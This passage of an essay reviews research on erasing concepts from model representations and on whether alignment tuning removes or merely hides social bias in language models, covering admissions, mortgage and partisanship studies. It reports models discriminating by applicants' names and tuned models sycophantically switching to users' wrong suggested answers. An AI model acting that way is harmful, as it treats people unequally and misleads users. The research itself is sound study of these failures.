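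The random control has become easier to pass, though, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the vectors vary along them. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for 1.6% of the total variation on average, and the directions that separate parts of speech probably account for far more. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variation, or erase another property that is just as easy to recover.

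### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Because BERT could rebuild an erased property, an edit at one layer can't show how much the whole model depends on it. Erasing the property at every layer is too destructive with INLP but not with LEACE, whose developers call this procedure concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's input, edit that input, and pass the result on. Then they fit a new eraser to the next layer's input, and so on through the last layer. They wait to fit each eraser because the earlier edits change its input, and an eraser fitted to the original vectors might miss information in the changed ones.

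They measured the effect in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Scrubbing part of speech raised this figure from 0.69 to 1.73 for LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 1.96 for LLaMA 30B. Erasing the same number of random directions at every layer left LLaMA 7B at 0.69.

This is strong evidence that these models depend on the erased directions, but weaker evidence of how much they need part of speech itself. Pythia 12B went from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from predicting each word by its frequency alone. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should do better, so some of the damage probably came from feeding the layers vectors unlike any they had received in training. The damage also depended on the erasure method, since a cruder one that ignores correlations between coordinates raised LLaMA 7B's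 figure to 3.24, almost twice the LEACE result.

### When the probe learns something else

All of these tests assume that the erased directions represent the property and not something correlated with it. Kumar and colleagues had proved that a probe for gender can also rely on profession, and they criticise amnesic probing for this reason.

In the earlier example of male and female surgeons and nurses, a frozen classifier that predicts profession from only the first coordinate, which holds profession, would always be right without using gender. After INLP's first projection, male surgeons and female nurses are at the origin, where this classifier can only guess. It still correctly classifies female surgeons, now at $(2,-2)$, and male nurses, at $(-2,2)$. If the groups are equally large, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and amnesic probing would wrongly suggest that the classifier had used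 gender.

Elazar and colleagues used a second control, which gives the erased labels back to the model and retrains its last step. If accuracy recovers, they take this as a sign that the missing property explains the drop. This control also fails in the example, because it seems to confirm the wrong conclusion. Adding 1 to the first coordinate for men and subtracting 1 for women gives both groups of surgeons a score of 1 and both groups of nurses −1, so accuracy returns to 100%.

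Kumar and colleagues tested the problem on classifiers that could not have learned to use the property, because each was trained only on examples with the same value of it. For example, one classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They then applied INLP and kept the classifiers frozen. Whenever the property and the task were associated in the data used for INLP, the contradiction classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

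Removing a property could even make a classifier depend on it. In a test on artificial sentences, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was used to remove sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. By the time INLP began to reduce the classifier's accuracy, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

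LEACE causes less damage, but the objection still applies. It makes men's and women's averages equal on every linear score. If more men than women are surgeons, this changes the output of a profession classifier even when the classifier ignores gender. A researcher running an amnesic test can mistake that change for evidence that the classifier uses gender. Part of speech raises a similar difficulty. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for part of speech may mainly detect which word it is given.

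A probe's accuracy is a poor indicator of this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared ordinary probes with probes trained after erasing a nuisance feature, one that should not matter. On the biographies, when the concept and the nuisance were strongly associated in the training data, the ordinary probes scored 0.22 for one language model and 0.24 for the other on the paper's measure of sensitivity to the nuisance. Erasure reduced both scores to 0.07 and changed the measure of how well the probes predicted the concept by only 0.001.

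### Race in simulated admissions and hiring

Researchers can also choose the directions by their effect on the model's decisions instead of by how well they predict a label. Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this with two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave the models invented profiles of university and job applicants, each with qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on each. In one set of profiles, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

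To find where the decision depended on race, they paired a target profile with a source profile and searched for a subspace $R$ of the model's internal vectors. The search replaced only the part of the target's vector that lies in $R$:

$$H'=P_R^{\perp}\,H(\text{target})+P_R\,H(\text{source})$$

$P_R$ keeps the component inside $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The search adjusted $R$ until the edited model gave the answer it would give if the target applicant had the source applicant's name. The edit produced that answer on up to 85% of new pairs for Gemma and somewhat more than 70% for LLaMA, where chance is about 50%.

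Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the influence of race by replacing each applicant's component in $R$ with the average over all races, or by deleting it. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions across the four racial groups when qualifications are the same. It ranges from 0, for equal treatment, to 50.

| Gemma, admissions | Bias score | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
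| No edit | 13.5 | 55% |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.8 | 60% |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.6 | 63% |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size | 0.0 | 0% |

The last row shows that a good bias score can be misleading. Deleting 500 random directions, about a quarter of the model's dimensions, made Gemma reject everyone, which counts as perfectly equal treatment. Instructing the model not to discriminate also worked badly, raising the bias score to 19.6 and lowering acceptance by 25 points.

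For admissions, the successful edits are better evidence than a probe's accuracy that Gemma uses the information, because they changed its decisions and it could still accept applicants. They don't prove that the subspace represents race. The search selected for any part of the vector that changed the answer, and the effect was strongest at the last word of the prompt, just before the model answers. The subspace may therefore partly represent an inclination towards "yes" that the name had already influenced.

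The other results strengthen this doubt. Deleting the subspace for hiring made Gemma reject every candidate. For LLaMA, averaging reversed the order of the groups in admissions and made hiring less equal, raising the bias score from 26.8 to 37.8. Applicants with Asian names went from the most likely to get an offer (83%) to the least likely (20%).

Gemma's admissions subspace did carry over to hiring, where averaging cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and barely changed the acceptance rate. It did not work as well when the layout changed. When the admissions prompt presented the same kind of information as a bulleted list, averaging cut the score from 9.5 to 3.1, but mainly because Gemma rejected nearly everyone, and the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. Gemma apparently stored or used race differently when the profile had bullet points.

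## What this precedent implies for claims about alignment tuning

When a tuned language model gives unbiased answers, researchers face the question that Gonen and Goldberg raised about word vectors. The bias may be gone, or it may only have stopped showing up in the measure that the developers targeted. The argument from precedent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A method that targets one measure of bias can satisfy that measure while other traces of the bias remain.
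2. Alignment tuning targets a model's answers.
3. So unbiased answers do not show that the underlying associations are gone.

The first premise is well supported. A classifier still recovered gender after hard debiasing, and most of LEACE's improvement to a profession classifier disappeared after retraining.

The second premise follows from how tuning works. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and training looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

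$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ scores how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is, and the KL term measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the model before tuning. Tam (2026) notes in *The Neutral Mask* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Both terms of the objective depend only on answer probabilities, so two models with the same answer probabilities get the same score, whatever internal vectors produce them.

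Unbiased answers are not enough to show that tuning has removed a model's biased associations, but this does not mean that the associations remain or that they would harm anyone. Several recent papers make the stronger claim that tuning suppresses bias without removing it. That claim needs evidence from tuned models, because the comparison with word vectors is inexact in several ways.

### Where the comparison fails

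We can calculate what projection leaves behind because it is a known edit to a fixed vector, but tuning adjusts weights throughout a network, so we can't calculate in advance how it will change a particular association.

Suppose a model's preference for "she" over "he" in sentences about nurses is the product $as$, where $s$ is the strength of a female association in an internal vector and $a$ is the weight that the next layer gives it. Training can bring the preference to zero by removing the association ($s=0$) or by giving it no weight ($a=0$). If gradient descent minimises $\tfrac12(as)^2$ in very small steps, $a^2-s^2$ stays constant, so the number that starts smaller ends at zero. If $a=2$ and $s=1$ at the start, the association disappears. If $a=1$ and $s=2$, the association remains at a strength of 1.73, but the next layer gives it no weight. The model's answers are the same in both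 cases. In a real model, other tasks use the same association, which favours keeping it, but this objective favours neither solution.

Unlike projection, tuning can also add things. It brings in new training data, which may create associations that the original model lacked.

People also use word vectors and tuned language models differently. Nearly everyone who downloaded word vectors trained a new system on top of them. Most people use a tuned language model only through its answers, so information left inside the model matters less to them. It matters more when someone retrains the model or passes its internal vectors to another program. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) mentions image search, content ranking and hiring tools as systems that reuse such vectors.

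### Representing a stereotype and holding it

A competent language model has to represent gender, race and common stereotypes. It needs gender to work out whom "she" refers to or to translate "the nurse" into French. It also needs the stereotype that nurses are women to explain why a joke about a male nurse is supposed to be funny, or to identify a discriminatory job advertisement. Knowing a stereotype does not imply believing it, just as a historian of racial segregation can know the stereotypes of the period in detail without sharing them.

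A model holds a stereotype, in the sense that matters here, if the association changes its answers where it should make no difference, such as when two loan applicants differ only in their names. So a probe that recovers a stereotype from a model does not show that the model holds it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, where they define bias as a systematic difference in treatment and regard knowledge of social reality as unproblematic in itself.

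This objection was weaker for word vectors, because the debiasing teams had set out to eliminate the scores that the 2019 experiments recovered. But developers of general-purpose language models want them to be able to tell men from women. Evidence about a tuned model is therefore hard to interpret until we know whether a study found that information is recoverable, that it affects answers, or only that the model behaves differently in different tests.

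### Gender bias before and after fine-tuning

Bouchouchi and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2019 design on language models. They further trained three instruction-tuned models on more than 12,000 examples from bias datasets, then measured the models' answers and internal vectors on the same prompts.

The prompts were neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse", which the model had to continue. Another language model judged whether each continuation made the person female, male or neither. With 60 continuations per profession, the score was

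$$\text{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17, so the training clearly worked on its own terms.

The researchers computed a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man" and projected each sentence's final vector onto it. After tuning, the professions were somewhat less spread out along this direction, but they were still more spread out along it than along nearly all of 200 random directions. Their order along it still matched the gender bias of the model's answers before tuning. Gender associations could therefore still be recovered from the tuned model.

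To test whether the associations affected answers, the researchers deleted the gender component from every vector at every layer. In the model before the extra tuning, this reduced the polarisation of professions, which measures how widely their scores spread around their average, from 0.44 to 0.08. When they told the tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time, polarisation rose to 0.39. Deleting the gender component reduced it to 0.11.

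This is evidence that the models used the gender direction, but it is weaker evidence of stereotypes than it seems. The direction comes from pairs like "she" and "he", so deleting it may leave a model less able to write about gender, and the score counts text that never mentions gender as unbiased. The 1950s instruction is also a poor test of prejudice, because an unprejudiced model that can describe the period accurately would produce the same stereotypes when the user asks for them.

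The results for ordinary requests were more worrying. Tuning cut the polarisation of Llama's answers from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories about the same professions, even though the prompts for these stories did not ask for 1950s gender roles. The training had reduced bias in some formats but not in another, so this failure was visible in the model's behaviour.

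### Even-handed mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model whose answers looked fair from the start. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, to approve or deny invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each of 1,500 pairs differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. Gemma approved 27.27% of applicants with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name.

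The researchers then averaged the difference between the two internal vectors of each pair at every layer $l$:

$$\mu^l=\frac1N\sum_i\left(h^l_{i,B}-h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

This vector's length grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Since the group averages differ, a linear probe could recover race from these data. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the growth as amplification, but the internal vectors seem to have grown along with the difference, which was about 1% of their size at both layers 24 and 46.

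To test causation, they added a multiple of the difference, $\alpha\mu^l$, to the vectors of 32 White-associated applicants whom Gemma had approved. With $\alpha=40$ at layers 18 to 24, nearly all the approvals became denials. Adding the difference in later layers had little effect. But the difference from layer 46, inserted at layer 24, reversed every approval at $\alpha=10$. They conclude that the late layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision, although it no longer affects the decision there.

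The intervention shows that the model's decisions can respond to this signal, but not that they normally do. If the natural difference is about 1% of a vector's size, multiplying it by 40 produces a change about 40% as large as the vector. Changing a name produces roughly the unamplified difference, and it altered 22 of 1,500 decisions.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect depends on race and not merely on the names being different. However, the method does not scale the vectors to a standard length before multiplying them, so a shorter vector also gives a weaker push. The same problem affects the comparison between layers, because the layer 46 vector is much longer than the layer 24 vector.

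The effect was also one-sided. Pushing approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average reversed few decisions, and pushing denied applications in either direction produced few approvals. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5 14B, where the effect was strongest for applications with Black-associated names. Llama 3.1 8B often stopped giving a valid answer before it changed its decision. If all three models had learned the same stereotype about who repays a loan, we would expect the same asymmetry in each.

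In a separate experiment, an automated search found instructions that did not mention race but made Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names. This result is better evidence of a practical problem than the steering result, because it required no access to the model's internal vectors. It also shows that the equal approval rates under the original prompt did not hold for every prompt.

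None of this shows what tuning did to the model. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application, so there was no earlier pattern of decisions to compare with the tuned model's. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of tuning is unclear, and that representations of race may serve legitimate purposes.

### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Tam did compare a model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after tuning, using political partisanship as the attribute. Meta had tuned it with demonstrations, selected answers and several rounds of DPO. An earlier study had trained a linear probe on the tuned model's vectors for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe scored the Republican tweet higher 93.5% of the time.

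Tam used the probe's direction $\omega$ to score 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned one. The completions also changed. The base model completed the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", while the tuned model called the subject a complex topic and began listing arguments.

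A more detailed test used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Tam identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden, by reading the tweets that activated them most. Some of these features were active for a few sentences in the base model, but all five were at zero for all 84 sentences in the tuned model. Tam then added individual features to both models' vectors. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally.

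Tam concludes from this that tuning disconnected the partisan structure from the output but left the structure intact. The evidence only partly supports the claim that the structure stayed intact. The probe came from the tuned model alone, and Tam warns in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan leanings. So there is good evidence that party can be recovered after tuning, but no matching measurement from before tuning.

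Tam also points out that adding a feature shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but this follows from arithmetic, since adding $\alpha d$ to any vector changes its score by $\alpha\,d\cdot\omega$. The inactive features and the unchanged text are what we would expect if tuning had removed these features from the process that produces answers.

In the earlier study, amplifying the whole probe direction reversed the stance of the tuned model's text, although sometimes towards the wrong party. This is the best evidence that something partisan still affects the tuned model's output. The individual features that Tam tested had no comparable effect.

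The scores also show how easily a probe can mislead. The tuned model averaged 0.169 on Tam's sentences, a more Republican score than the average Republican tweet's 0.080, even though the model's text was balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of this score to a constant that reflects the collection of tweets, and most of the features' net contribution to one feature for formal writing with numbered points. Republican members of Congress had apparently used that style more often.

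### What behaviour alone can show

Researchers can also look for hidden bias without examining a model's internals, by testing it on several kinds of task. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering seven kinds of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste. In their opening example, a model refuses to choose between people of two castes to lead a temple committee, but then fills the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin", the name of a high caste.

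Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice. The table compares an openly discriminatory prompt, which asks the model to choose between people, with one that asks it to complete a sentence.

| | Choosing between people: refused | Score when answered | Completing a sentence: refused | Score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 16.1% | 0.980 | 9.7% | 0.815 |
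| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 1.00 | 1.6% | 0.574 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on explicit tests and reproduce them on implicit ones. Their table does not fit that summary. When the models answered the openly discriminatory question instead of refusing, they chose the stereotype almost every time. Even if refusals count as unbiased, GPT-5.4-mini made a stereotyped choice in up to 77% of these prompts, compared with up to 56% of the sentence completions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did counter stereotypes on another explicit test, scoring only 0.156 when asked which of two sentences was more plausible. But the average score on that test was 0.537, so the two explicit tests differed from each other by more than the table's two columns of scores do.

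The models refused to fill in blanks more often when the description was negative than when it was positive. The refusal rates were 13.6% and 3.4% for race, and 8.7% and 1.0% for caste. A model that refuses to call one caste polluted but calls another pure still conveys the same hierarchy.

Some of the prompts also measure knowledge: "Brahmin" is the historically accurate answer in a sentence about who "was considered" pure and sacred. The study didn't test base models or internal vectors, so it shows only that behaviour differs between test formats. This supports the modest conclusion of the argument from precedent, but not the claim in the paper's title that tuning redirected the bias.

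Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, had the comparison with base models that Kumar and colleagues lacked. They tuned Llama 3 8B with three preference methods and Mistral 7B with one of them. Then they tested for bias against speakers of African American English, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in that dialect ($x_i$) and in standard American English ($y_i$). After a prompt such as 'He says "…". He is', they compared the probability of each personality trait $t$:

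$$q(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference. Before tuning, Llama associated very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral ones with standard English, and none of the methods changed this pattern much. DPO raised the scores by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. For nearly every trait, the probability after African American English therefore rose by about 19% relative to the probability after standard English, so the order of the traits barely changed. When the prompts explicitly named a racial group, the scores changed more and did so less evenly, by −0.365 on average with a standard deviation of 0.232.

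This before-and-after comparison of the same model supports the view that tuning can leave indirect bias unchanged. But most of the training data concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, not dialect, so the experiment provides little evidence about what tuning could do if developers aimed it at this bias.

### Less information about race, more biased answers

The simple reading that tuning hides bias assumes that a model with less information about race would be less biased. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where the opposite happened. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B two kinds of prompt containing the words "black" and "white". Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair each word with "revolver" or "wallet".

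| | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative item | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

To find out why, the researchers examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. The "race-blind score" is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". The score was −0.022 for the base model and 0.188 for the tuned one, so the tuned model represented the words more as colours.

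Tuning strengthened the model's representation of race where the context made race obvious and weakened it where the words were ambiguous. With names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the score was −0.038 in the base model and −0.345 in the tuned one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the weaker representation is why the ambiguous prompts failed to trigger the behaviour that suppresses biased answers.

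They tested this by restoring the racial meaning of "black" and "white" in the tuned 8B model. Replacing its vectors for the two words with vectors from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the early layers to treat the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.3%, somewhat below the neutral 50%. The first experiment is better evidence for the proposed cause, because the fine-tuning examples included statements about racial disparities at work. Those examples may have changed the model's answers about race as well as its recognition of when the words refer to race.

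The implicit prompts may not have measured racial bias. When the researchers stated that the words were colours, the tuned 70B model scored 93.6%, almost the same as without the statement. When names were used instead, it scored 38.5%, leaning away from the stereotype. The model may have been matching a dark colour with guilt and weapons, as much Western symbolism does. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for a product, but an association that meets it is weak evidence of a racial attitude.

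The result still counts against equating erasure with fairness. The tuned model represented race less in these prompts, but its answers looked more racist, and restoring the information made them look less so. The interventions show that this information affects the answers, but in the opposite direction from what the word-vector precedent suggests. The study covers one ambiguity in one model family, so the pattern may not generalize.

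### Biases that tuning creates or strengthens

The view that tuning hides bias also assumes that the bias was there before tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and for six similar reactions to misleading cues. One prompt added "I think the answer is (C)" to a multiple-choice question, and another included examples with wrong answers. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

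| Model family | Switched answers, base model | Switched answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model hardly ever switched. Raw counts could mislead, because a model can abandon a right answer only if it could give one first. OLMo's developers published its intermediate versions, and in those the switching rate on questions the model could answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after training on demonstrations alone. Qwen's base model was the exception and already behaved like a tuned model. This may be because its pretraining data included text written by tuned models, though the study could not test that explanation.

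A base model might still represent the cue's influence without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the tuned model had switched, and trained a probe to predict this label from the base model's vectors. They scored the probes on ranking, where 0.5 is guessing. For the six biases they could test across datasets, the scores in the four families other than Qwen averaged about 0.57 for base models and 0.75 for tuned ones. The base-model probes scored clearly above guessing only for the explicit suggestion from a user, at 0.70.

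The directions also affected answers. Subtracting them from the tuned models' vectors restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the switched cases, while subtracting a random direction restored fewer than 5%. Tuning had turned a faint signal into one that changed these models' answers, rather than covering up an old bias. A tendency to follow hints is not a social stereotype, so this finding does not rule out that tuning hides stereotypes. It does rule out the general assumption that any bias in a tuned model must come from pretraining.

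For gender, Marin-Llobet and colleagues found a mixture of both. They showed four tuned vision-language models images of faceless workers in 15 occupations. Most of the models avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the person. When told to guess, they called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of cases, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. For several occupations held mostly by women, the researchers' measure of the internal image vectors leaned female in the middle layers but lost that signal towards the output. In one model family, the base version showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so tuning seems to have amplified it.

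Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the 2019 experiments as a precedent, but their result differs. The models' internal association matched both the stereotype and the labour statistics, while their answers showed a different bias and tended to treat an unidentified person as male. Removing a gender direction made the models guess "female" less often, so the association did influence their answers. The researchers leave open whether a model that reflects the visual culture it learned from is biased or simply faithful to it.

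Tuning does not always separate what a model represents from what it writes. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared gender stereotypes in the embeddings and outputs of BERT, Llama 2 7B and its tuned version, Llama 2 7B Chat. The two matched most closely in the tuned model, with a correlation of 0.55. If tuning mainly hid stereotypes, we would expect a weaker match there. The correlation does not establish a causal link between stereotypes in the embeddings and those in the outputs.

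### The case for judging models by their behaviour

Because internal evidence is so hard to interpret, one could reasonably argue that only behaviour across realistic uses matters. Only the model's decision affects a mortgage applicant. If an association never changes an answer in practice, it harms nobody, and removing it might make the model worse at understanding people. On this view, Tripathy and Buckmann's most important finding is the equal approval rate. Decisions differed in 22 of their 1,500 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a racial gap in approvals of more than about three quarters of a percentage point for that prompt.

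Bouchouchi and colleagues' results further support this view. Gender associations remained in the model's vectors for both reading exercises and bedtime stories, so an internal measurement would have raised the same concern about both. The stories were still biased and the exercises much less so, but this difference was visible only in the texts themselves.

But the behavioural view requires far more testing than a standard benchmark provides. Tuning data may include the benchmarks themselves, as Bouchouchi and colleagues' did, and good results on them are then as uninformative as the adversary's failure was for the tweet encoders. The mortgage model treated applicants equally under one set of instructions and unequally under others. Nobody can try every instruction, and customers may retrain the model or reuse its vectors after testing.

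Internal evidence is most useful for deciding what else to test. Tam suspects, for example, that a long conversation in which users reveal their politics could bring partisan answers back. Researchers can check this guess by having such conversations and reading the answers.
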